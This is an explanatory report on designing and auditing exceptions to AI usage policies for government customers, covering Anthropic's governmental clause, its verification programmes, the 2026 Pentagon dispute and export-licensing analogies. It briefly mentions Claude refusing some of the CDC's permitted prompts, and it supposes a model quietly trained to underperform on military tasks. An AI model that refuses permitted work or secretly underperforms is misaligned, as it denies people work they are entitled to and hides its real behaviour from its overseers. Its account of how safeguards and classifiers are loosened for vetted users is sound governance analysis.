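# Exceptions to AI usage policies for government customers: how to design, review and audit them

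## What an exception to a usage policy is

A usage policy is an AI developer's published set of rules about what customers may not do with its models. Customers agree to the rules when they open an account or sign a contract, and the developer enforces them by monitoring use and cutting off accounts. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared developers' policies and sorted the prohibitions into 127 categories.

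An exception to a usage policy is a developer's written permission for a named customer to use a model in a specified way that the policy otherwise forbids. A state customer, meaning a government body or a contractor acting for one, may ask for an exception because usage policies forbid some ordinary, lawful government work, such as following suspects, buying weapons and reading other people's messages. The developer can attach conditions, such as a cap on the number of users, a duty to keep logs or an expiry date. It also has to check the end use (what the model is finally for) and the end user (who finally uses it), since a ministry may buy access for an agency that isn't named in the paperwork.

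### Where the rules collide with state work

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective 12 November 2026, binds everyone who sends input to Claude models, including people who use them through a cloud provider or reseller. Four of its prohibitions conflict with things that states routinely do.

The widest prohibition concerns tracking. Nobody may use Claude to track a person or their property without that person's consent, whether by location, biometrics, online activity, communications or associations. This covers both live tracking and analysis of old records. Anthropic names facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations as examples. The prohibition has no exception for warrants, so a detective who lawfully holds six months of a suspect's phone records still may not use Claude to trace the suspect's movements from them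 without the suspect's consent.

Anthropic also bars anyone from using Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, from opening an investigation through arrest and charge to sentence and early release. The ban applies even if a person reviews Claude's suggestion. In most other sensitive fields, Anthropic accepts a model's recommendation as long as a qualified person reviews it and the person affected learns that AI was involved. A welfare office can use Claude this way to assess eligibility for benefits, and an immigration authority can use it to help decide an asylum claim.

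The weapons rule covers design, production and testing, as well as software for targeting and fire control, and it does not distinguish between a militia and a defence ministry. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (June 2024) had a much shorter rule that did not mention targeting or fire-control software, so the current rule conflicts with more of a defence ministry's work, at least on paper.

Anthropic also forbids breaking into a system, looking for its vulnerabilities or building tools to intercept communications without the system owner's authorisation. Signals intelligence consists largely of doing these things without that authorisation.

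Governments can still be customers. Anthropic states that its prohibitions concern how people use its products and do not exclude any industry, so an army can have Claude summarise maintenance manuals and needs an exception only for prohibited uses.

### The clause for governmental customers

Anthropic reserves the power to depart from its usage policy in a sentence near the top of the policy. It may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. Safeguards are technical measures that limit what a model will do, such as training it to refuse, classifiers that block outputs, and monitoring. The sentence granting this power appeared word for word in the June 2024 policy, though much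 of the text around it has since changed.

The power extends only to governmental customers, which leaves a contractor working for an intelligence agency in an uncertain position. A government that meets every element is still not entitled to an exception, because granting one is discretionary. The test refers to the harms that the policy already addresses, so a reviewer has to decide whether some other protection can replace the prohibition. Suppose the rule against tracking exists to protect people from unaccountable surveillance. Deleting the rule without replacing it would prevent none of that harm, but a contract that permits tracking of foreign military units, requires logs and excludes the customer's own residents might prevent much of it.

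The weak point of the clause is that Anthropic alone decides whether the protections are adequate. The clause does not define "adequate" or require Anthropic to publish its decision or let an outsider review it. Anthropic also earns money from the contract it is reviewing.

A customer's "legal authorities" are also an unreliable standard for tailoring restrictions. A national intelligence service's authorities are broad and partly secret, and the government can expand them. If a developer keeps tailoring its restrictions until they match the customer's authorities exactly, it has written an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the usage policy says. Only the adequacy test keeps a tailored exception from becoming such a clause.

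Anthropic published its first exceptions of this kind in 2024, when it put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on the Amazon cloud marketplace that serves the US intelligence community. Anthropic said its contracts allowed "carefully selected" agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence and sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early to give diplomats time to act. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

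Anthropic limited the arrangement to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). This level comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are. The permission therefore covered models of known ability and did not extend automatically to more capable later models. The level and the models date from 2024, but this way of limiting an exception is still worth using.

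It is harder to tell how the company selected agencies, because the announcement gives no criteria. An article in Anthropic's help centre restated the position in slightly more detail, giving foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow and adding domestic surveillance to the bans that remain. Because the article uses the phrase "for example", its list of remaining bans describes only one arrangement, and another agency's contract could have a different list. It is also unclear whether Anthropic examined each agency's projects or only the agency. If it examined only the agency, the arrangement is close to a class exception, which covers every customer or use of a described kind without a review of each case.

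### Four arrangements that look alike

When news comes out that an agency is using a model for, say, surveillance, an exception is only one of the possible explanations.

| Arrangement | What changes | Who benefits | Where it is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | The rule stands, and one customer may depart from it | The named customer | A contract, often unpublished |
| Reading of the rule | Nothing: the rule never covered the use | Anyone making the same use | The policy's text or guidance on it |
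| Rewrite of the rule | The rule itself | Every customer | A new version of the policy |
| Loosened safeguards | What the model will do in practice, while the rule stands | Approved users | The terms of an access programme |

A reading of a policy is easy to mistake for an exception because the outcome for the agency is the same. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, relaying a Semafor report, described frustration at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement over Anthropic's surveillance rule. OpenAI, by contrast, barred only "unauthorized" monitoring. An officer with a court order can argue that the monitoring is authorised, and on that reading needs no exception from OpenAI, while the same officer would need one from Anthropic.

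In June 2024 Anthropic banned all official law-enforcement applications except back-office work, such as document summaries and accounting, and data analysis to find missing persons. These were class exceptions, because any police force could rely on them without asking. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced simpler language because the various exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses the company permitted, and said that what it allowed had not changed. But the November 2026 text does not mention missing persons, who cannot consent to a search. A police force that used the old permission now has to rely on the 2025 assurance and a generous reading of the tracking rule, so written permission would be safer for both the force and Anthropic.

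Loosening a usage policy by rewriting it changes the rule for every user at once. Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade using Claude to lobby or to promote a candidate, party or position. Users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and from September 2025 Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive or that targeted voters and campaigns. In November 2026 it lifted the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of that year's changes as clarifications of existing rules. Even so, a campaign consultant who could not use Claude to target individual voters in early November may now be able to, without the application, review and conditions that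 an exception would have required.

Loosening a safeguard is different from making an exception to a usage policy, because safeguards are separate from the policy's rules and do not match them perfectly. Classifiers block some work that the policy permits, so Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. It runs two programs to let legitimate users past such blocks, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program.

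Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals as well as organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses) and the development of exploits. Only organisations qualify, with up to 75 users each, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
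- Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Applicants must detail what they cannot do under Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government.

Government teams can apply. A team that wants Red Team Access must give its name, its lead and its approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves each test in advance. It must also show competence through certified staff, public work or a redacted test report. Anthropic normally requires data to be retained so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Some activities, including denial-of-service attacks and election interference, remain prohibited in every tier.

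The verification programme does not grant exceptions, although a designer of an exceptions procedure could borrow much from it. Its page includes the sentence "Our Usage Policy still applies in full." Suppose a national cyber agency tests the government's own networks, which the usage policy permits because the owner has authorised the tests. If a classifier blocks that work, the verification programme is the remedy. The agency also wants to enter a server run by a foreign ransomware gang, without the gang's authorisation, and no tier of the programme permits that. For this second job the agency needs an exception, and probably adjusted safeguards as well, since a contract does not stop a classifier from blocking the work. Mistaking loosened safeguards for an exception is more dangerous than granting an exception and leaving the safeguards unchanged. Once safeguards are loosened for the first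 job, the model may well assist with the second, and then only the agency's respect for the rule and Anthropic's monitoring can prevent it.

Anthropic seems to have had that risk in mind. In an earlier version of the page from October 2026, it wrote that it was more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because the risk that capabilities are passed on or repurposed is higher there. The current page omits this passage, but reviewers may still apply the same caution.

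The biology scheme works the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a different model, Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, and promised access for trusted users. Anthropic made similar exceptions before the current programmes. In an account of its earlier safeguards, it reported giving some users models without the output classifiers after manually checking the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security.

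OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a set of Trusted Access partnerships. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use* lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European states among the partners, under a cyber-defence programme called Daybreak. It also mentions expanded access to a model named GPT-Rosalind for selected US and allied partners in public health and biodefence. Government customers sometimes want more than vetted access that bypasses one classifier. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for such a system. A request like that concerns safeguards, and may or may not involve changing the rules they enforce.

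### Government use under OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI once had the bluntest rule of the three companies. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces an older OpenAI policy that forbade "military and warfare" uses, weapons development, and high-risk government decision-making, which included law enforcement and migration decisions. By October 2025 the rule was narrower. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, and required OpenAI's prior review and approval for national security or intelligence work, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*. OpenAI had thus moved from a flat prohibition to case-by-case permission by writing an approval step into the public rule. Anthropic instead keeps its prohibition and reserves the power to make exceptions by contract.

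The two companies also treated human review differently. In 2025, OpenAI prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review, and an earlier version of its *Usage policies* (2025) listed national security, migration and law enforcement among the sensitive areas. A prosecutor who checked the model's recommendation could comply with OpenAI's rule on human review and still breach Anthropic's policy.

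OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) replaced the October 2025 version on 20 November 2026. OpenAI has also published separate principles for governments on national security and law enforcement, which rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, among other uses. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which announced its own Pentagon agreement, OpenAI criticised other laboratories for cutting back their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI was describing its competitors, but its point applies to any exception, because a limit that exists only in a document depends on the customer to follow it.

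*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* recorded that Google's policy in 2024 prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". Anthropic's policy applies the same consent test, and both conflict with police and intelligence work that monitors people without their consent. The paper also cautioned against taking such policies at face value, because a developer may have negotiated a custom contract with, for example, a weapons manufacturer. Outsiders who read only the public rule cannot tell how far it still applies.

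### Why exceptions are hard to design

A developer that never grants exceptions rules out some valuable work. A flat ban on tracking, for example, prevents much of the analysis that uncovers trafficking networks or warns of attacks. Customers with money and political influence also keep pressing, as the agencies in Gizmodo's account did, and the developer may eventually decide the rule is untenable and drop it for everyone. OpenAI's old military ban is gone, though that doesn't prove a procedure for exceptions would have saved it. Without such a procedure, a company that finds a request reasonable can only refuse it or change the rule.

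Exceptions can also be too easy to get. If every agency that asks gets one, the prohibition restricts only customers who never wanted to do what it forbids. Other agencies will cite the first exception when they ask for their own, and the agency that received it will ask for a little more. A developer that kept no record of why it granted the first exception will struggle to refuse these requests. So the exception has to be narrow enough, and the reasons for it specific enough, that the developer can still apply the rule to other customers and to the same customer's next request.

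Governments have worked on a similar problem for decades in export licensing. A US company that wants to sell controlled goods abroad applies to one of two offices. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles goods with civil and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) handles defence articles under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The application identifies the goods, the end user and the end use. Officials can refuse it, approve it or approve it with conditions. They can also order an end-use check, an inspection or inquiry into whether the end user and end use are as declared.

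The other comparison is with dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, such as work that makes a pathogen spread more easily. US policy has relied heavily on research institutions' own committees to identify such projects and to agree with researchers and funders on ways to reduce the risk.

Export licensing and DURC review are fair comparisons because in both, as with exceptions to AI usage policies, someone must judge a proposed use before it happens, largely on the applicant's own description, attach conditions, and find out later whether the description was true. In DURC review, the institution that judges a project also benefits if it goes ahead. The same is true of AI developers, but mostly not of export licensing.

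In export licensing the state licenses a private party, and in DURC review it sets the rules under which institutions police their own scientists. When a developer grants an exception, the roles are reversed and a private party licenses the state. An exporter who lies to BIS risks prosecution, whereas an agency that misleads a developer risks losing a contract and may be able to classify the evidence. The agency's government can also change the law that defines the agency's authorities, or use its powers as buyer and regulator against the developer, as Anthropic found in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The developer does have one advantage over export licensing officers, who lose control of a machine tool once it has shipped. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can watch how the customer uses the model and switch it off.

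## What power a developer has to set conditions on a government

An exception process works only if the developer can refuse. A government that can use the AI however it wants has no reason to apply for permission, accept conditions or submit to audits. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested Anthropic's ability to refuse. Anthropic would not permit two uses, and nobody has forced it to allow them. But the department then barred the company from supplying the military, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion.

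### The terms before the dispute

The Pentagon was already using Claude on much looser terms than the public usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users in January 2026 could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic's 2024 contracts with intelligence agencies had still banned malicious cyber operations, so the permissions seem to have widened within two years. Two prohibitions stayed in place throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

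Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing either prohibition, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. The Pentagon or its contractors ran the Pentagon's version of the model, Claude Gov. Anthropic could not read the prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

For a while the Pentagon accepted this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

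### From the directive to the refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, a Pentagon negotiator who accepted the two prohibitions would have departed from the Secretary's order.

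Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the prohibitions on different grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet be relied on in autonomous weapons and that a mistake there could be grave. Anthropic also held that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

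Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none would ever hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

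Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote "I think we are very close here".

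More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The $200 million agreement was therefore a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose, and any developer thinking of refusing a government has to take losses of this kind into account.

### Two laws and two courts

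Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate suits. It filed both on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The statutes define a supply chain risk differently, which helps to explain why Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington. The right-hand column below is based on the account of the appeals court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

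| | Section 3252 of the military procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | These, and "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court and result | Northern District of California set the designation aside on 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2-1 on 25 September |
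| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Anthropic had criticised it in public | Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | The record showed none that the Pentagon had considered | The Pentagon could skip them and make a clean break |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But Lin made clear that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, so her ruling protects a developer from punishment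 for refusing its demands but doesn't help the developer keep the customer.

The D.C. Circuit gave less protection. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held them irrelevant, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings stand and Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 Act.

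Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. The ruling may well not last, but a developer negotiating with the Pentagon has to treat it as the law until the full court decides otherwise.

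### What the ruling means for exceptions

The majority's reading treats a developer's technical control over its model, such as training it to refuse or keeping the power to switch it off, as a supply chain risk. This makes it risky for a developer to back a written limit with technical enforcement. Giving up that control does not seem to help much. Anthropic had no access to deployed models and still lost, because it would train the next version, as every AI developer does. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that models are unpredictable. Other companies' models are unpredictable black boxes too. The clearest difference between Anthropic and a supplier the Pentagon would keep was that Anthropic had refused the term. The technology trade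 association CCIA wrote in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of activities that count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain.

A developer therefore gains little legal safety by choosing weaker safeguards, and may as well choose them on their merits. It can partly address the fear behind the ruling, which the majority described as "the deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before approving it for use. A contract could make this a right by letting the customer keep its current version until it accepts the next one. This wouldn't answer the point about amber, because the customer will eventually want the new model, but it would prevent safeguards from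 changing in the middle of an operation.

On milder measures, the majority held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of a "granular inquiry" into every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. A process for granting exceptions is such an inquiry. The Pentagon may still agree to one, but the ruling leaves it free to end the whole relationship when one request goes badly. A developer that refuses to help with targeting software may also lose its contract for maintenance manuals. Developers should settle as many uses as they can before signing, while both sides still want the deal, and answer later requests quickly, because an official who finds the process slow can lawfully end the relationship instead.

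Anthropic's offer of exceptions became part of the case against it. Michael wrote in his memorandum, the main justification for the designation, that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such restriction beyond its usage policy. In a later declaration, Michael traced the charge to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. The court's order gives only Michael's version of the meeting.

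Whatever Anthropic meant, approval by telephone is a poor design. An officer who needs an answer in ten minutes can't supply the evidence a review requires, and the developer's employee who answers can't check it. The employee will either approve every request or delay an operation on a guess. If the developer and the government define the permitted use beforehand, the officer only has to read the exception.

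A government can also hold it against a developer when safeguards block permitted work. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The California record includes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers still brought up the incident repeatedly. A developer that grants an exception should test the permitted tasks on the customer's version before the customer relies on it.

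Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent would give a developer much more freedom to set conditions. The 2018 Act lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and Henderson read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think the law reached "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. On this view, whether a restriction is allowed depends on whether the customer knew about it. Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in its terms from the start. A developer that quietly trained a model to do worse at military tasks would still be covered by the Act under Henderson's reading, so any limit built into the model should also appear in the contract.

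### The question about Venezuela

The Pentagon also objected to a question from Anthropic about how its technology was used. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive then questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation while talking to a contractor that supplied the military with software. Michael wrote that the terms of use clearly permitted what the contractor had done, and that the query "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

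Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, and he said publicly on 26 February that it had never objected to particular military operations. According to Bot Mutiny, however, press reports that Anthropic put into the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, the data-analysis contractor, about the part Anthropic's technology played in the capture of Maduro. The Northern District of California could not tell whether the executive had doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. The court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything.

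Both accounts may be partly true. An executive could have asked an innocent question, and an officer who heard about it second-hand could reasonably have wondered whether the software would keep working. But a developer that isn't allowed to ask how customers use its model cannot check whether they are staying within an exception. The developer should send such questions to a named official through a channel that both sides agreed to at the start, and the contract should say that a question does not interrupt service. A worried executive who calls the contractor instead is making the kind of ad hoc inquiry that the Pentagon cited.

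### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have their own contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, and its clause on AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies, including usage policies that bind an agency only because the contract refers to them or because an employee clicked "accept".

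How much control a developer loses depends on what else the clause grants. If the contract allows the government any lawful use, it overrides a ban on tracking people without their consent wherever that tracking is lawful. If the contract only says which document prevails in a conflict, the ban still applies unless another term contradicts it.

A negotiated limit is also more likely to hold if it is a term of the order and not just part of the developer's policy. Suppose a developer lets an immigration agency use a model to trace smuggling networks, on condition that the agency doesn't use it to follow asylum seekers' lawyers. If that condition appears only in the developer's policy, the agency can cite the standard clause and ignore the condition. If the contracting officer has signed it as a term of the order, the developer can argue that the government agreed to it, although the order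 would also need a term giving the condition precedence over the standard clause. A developer selling through GSA should therefore write both the exception and its limits into the order and leave as little as possible to the policy.

### Who should decide what the state may do

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government is democratically accountable, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a programme, whereas Amodei answers to a board and to investors. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The argument applies under any administration. If an AI company may refuse surveillance work because it distrusts the people in charge, another may refuse the next administration's work on tax fraud or gun licensing. An army with a dozen suppliers would also struggle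 to fight if each supplier set its own code of conduct.

The best reply is that a company that declines to sell something does not decide what the state does. The Pentagon could still use autonomous weapons, with another company's model or its own. An article on the legal site Lawfare noted that the government can drop a vendor by ordinary means, for instance by telling prime contractors not to use it as a subcontractor on particular contracts. In an extreme case, the government can seek to bar the company from government work under the proper procedures. Elected officials can keep full control of military decisions without the power to punish a company that won't take part.

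This reply is weaker once the customer depends on the product. Turning down a contract leaves the government where it was, but withdrawing a system already in the field may leave soldiers without something they were counting on. When only a few companies can build comparable models, even a refusal to sell begins to look like a veto. A developer therefore has its strongest claim to set limits before it signs a contract, and it should be slow to add new ones afterward.

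Reliability is probably the developer's most convincing reason to refuse, because the developer has seen its model fail in ways the customer may not have. The Pentagon could reply that it tests the models itself and that commanders accept unreliable equipment in wartime when the alternatives are worse. That reply is fair when the risk falls on its own soldiers, but weaker when it falls on civilians near a target, who never agreed to it.

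Anthropic's argument about surveillance is harder to settle. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for ten million phones. The records might do little harm for years because nobody has time to read them. A model could use them to build a profile of every owner within days, and no legislature has considered whether to allow that. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the executive's lawyers first decide what is lawful, perhaps in secret, and a court may not review the question for years. The government can answer that Congress should close the gap, and that a company that closes it by contract imposes a rule nobody voted for. But such a rule binds only a customer that signed it, and Congress can replace it at any time. A developer that relies on this argument should name the gap in the law and agree to reopen the limit once a legislature has dealt with it.

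The two claims conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Whether to raid a compound is the government's decision, but a company can reasonably decide whether to supply a tool for a whole category of work, provided it says so in advance. Amodei accepted roughly this division in his statement, saying that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies. An exception process stays within the developer's role if it reviews kinds of use ahead of time rather than individual operations.

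### What leverage remains

Competition among developers mostly helps the government. Hegseth could set a three-day deadline because other vendors were available, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Competition helps a developer only while its model can do things that its rivals' models cannot.

Anthropic had some of that kind of leverage. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Michael was still negotiating after the designation. In April Anthropic briefed officials across the government on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it less than two months after the President told every agency to stop using the company's products. An injunction from the California court had lifted that order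 in late March. Agencies evidently wanted the model enough to work with a company the President had called "radical left".

A developer can't rely on this kind of dependence for protection. It shrinks whenever a rival releases a better model, and it gives the government a reason to compel supply. Hegseth did not follow through on the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so Anthropic's case did not settle whether the government can use the Act to remove a model's usage terms. The government would be more likely to test that question against a developer whose model the military couldn't replace.

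A developer can better afford to refuse a government's terms if it has other customers. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Developers can also sell to foreign governments, and OpenAI already has several partners among them in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Neither Hegseth's directive nor the GSA clause binds these governments, or a city police force that buys directly from the developer. An exception process may work better with these customers than with the Pentagon, because they have fewer ways to punish a refusal. Foreign governments may also ask for protections of their own, since a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would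 not protect Canadians, for example.

Developers would strengthen their bargaining position most by setting joint terms. The Pentagon can replace a single developer that refuses its demands. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the four or five leading developers all kept the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon could exclude them only by using weaker models. Some support for this already exists. The Clearinghouse docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, and from four technology trade associations, though none of the briefs commits a company to turn down a contract.

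Competitors that agree among themselves on what they will refuse to sell also risk an antitrust complaint. It would be safer for each developer to adopt a published outside standard independently, or for all of them to ask Congress for a law that binds every supplier. Either course requires companies to argue in public about what governments should be allowed to do with their models. They may now be less willing to do so. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

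## Deciding which prohibitions may be excepted and wording the exception

Before any request arrives, a developer should decide which prohibitions it is willing to relax. It then has to word each exception so that an official, an auditor and a judge would all read it the same way.

### Sorting the prohibitions into tiers

A developer can sort its prohibitions into three tiers. It never grants exceptions to the first tier. It grants exceptions to the second case by case, after reviewing a named customer's request. For the third, it publishes a class exception, which customers do not have to request.

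US export rules make similar distinctions. Among the strictest is the ITAR's list of proscribed destinations, including China, Iran and North Korea, to which the United States refuses defence articles as a matter of policy. The State Department may still make exceptions to the ITAR, including this list, for undue hardship or in the national interest. Under the EAR, BIS decides many applications case by case. For others, such as most sales to many of the companies on its Entity List of restricted buyers, it applies a presumption of denial, under which officials start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve.

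The EAR's licence exceptions are at the lenient end and correspond to class exceptions. An exporter checks whether a shipment meets the published terms and, if it does, sends it without applying for a licence. One exception lets an engineer take a work laptop abroad temporarily. Another covers several dozen friendly countries but requires the buyer to sign a statement accepting its terms first, so a class exception can also carry conditions.

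| Tier | What belongs in it | Possible examples from Anthropic's policy | Nearest export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never excepted | Uses whose harm no condition could contain | Designing biological weapons; faking statements by election officials | ITAR proscribed destinations |
| Case by case | Uses that the right conditions could make acceptable | Tracking a suspect under a warrant; entering a criminal gang's server | EAR case-by-case review, with a presumption of denial for the riskier requests |
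| Class exception | Uses that look alike each time and do little harm if a customer strays | Searching for missing persons | EAR licence exceptions |

The developer has to decide on exceptions use by use, because the headings of a usage policy are too broad. One section of Anthropic's policy covers tracking people without their consent, scoring them on their social behaviour and identifying content for a government to censor. A warrant, a named suspect and a log of every query might make tracking tolerable, but it is hard to think of a condition that would justify secretly scoring a whole population on its trustworthiness.

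The European Union's AI Act does this kind of sorting inside a single prohibition. Article 5(1)(h) bars police from using AI to identify people live and at a distance in public places, typically by matching faces on street cameras against a database. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the only three purposes for which a member state may allow it:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
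- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in an offence that the Act lists, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

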